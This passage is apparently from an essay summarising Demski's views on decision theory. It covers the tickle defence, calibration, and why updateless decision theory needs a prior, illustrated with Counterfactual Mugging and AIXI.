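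This reply is strong if decision theory is advice, because people often don't know their own motives and still need advice. A designer has less reason to accept it, since nobody deliberately builds an agent to lack self-knowledge. Demski adds that even an agent without introspection can learn how it tends to behave from its past behaviour, which is enough for the tickle defence.

Demski nevertheless concedes that calibration isn't always realistic. Agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they will ever become calibrated. Demski would give up calibration only in exchange for guarantees about learning.

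It is also unclear how much a procedure gains from a problem for which it isn't calibrated. Demski usually counts the lack of calibration in the procedure's favour, because nobody can blame it for a mistake in a situation that can't arise for it. But sometimes the procedure may be at fault. Two procedures can be compared directly only on problems that are calibrated for both.

### The need for a prior

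The largest drawback Demski concedes is that updateless decision theory needs a prior, the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. Every observation-calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that does best in it, but no single procedure does best in all of them, because a decision-point contains only the agent's current beliefs.

In Counterfactual Mugging, the value of a policy of paying depends on t, the prior probability of tails. The policy is worth 10,000t − 100(1 − t), which is positive only if t is above about 0.0099. After learning that the coin landed heads, the agent is certain of heads whatever t was. A problem with t = 0.5 and one with t = 0.001 can therefore present the procedure with the same decision-point, even though the best response is to pay in the first and refuse in the second. Causal and evidential decision theory don't need t, because they recommend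 refusing in both, but causal decision theory needs causal information that evidential decision theory doesn't need.

This poses little difficulty for an agent like AIXI, which starts with a prior over all computable environments. For other agents it is hard to say what the prior should be, especially which mathematical truths it should already include. An agent whose prior includes the relevant digit of π can't treat that digit like a coin toss. The problem is worse if an agent acquires new concepts, because its old prior gave no probabilities to propositions the agent couldn't yet express. Demski suggests storing the prior in the subjective state alongside the current beliefs, so that the agent could revise both.
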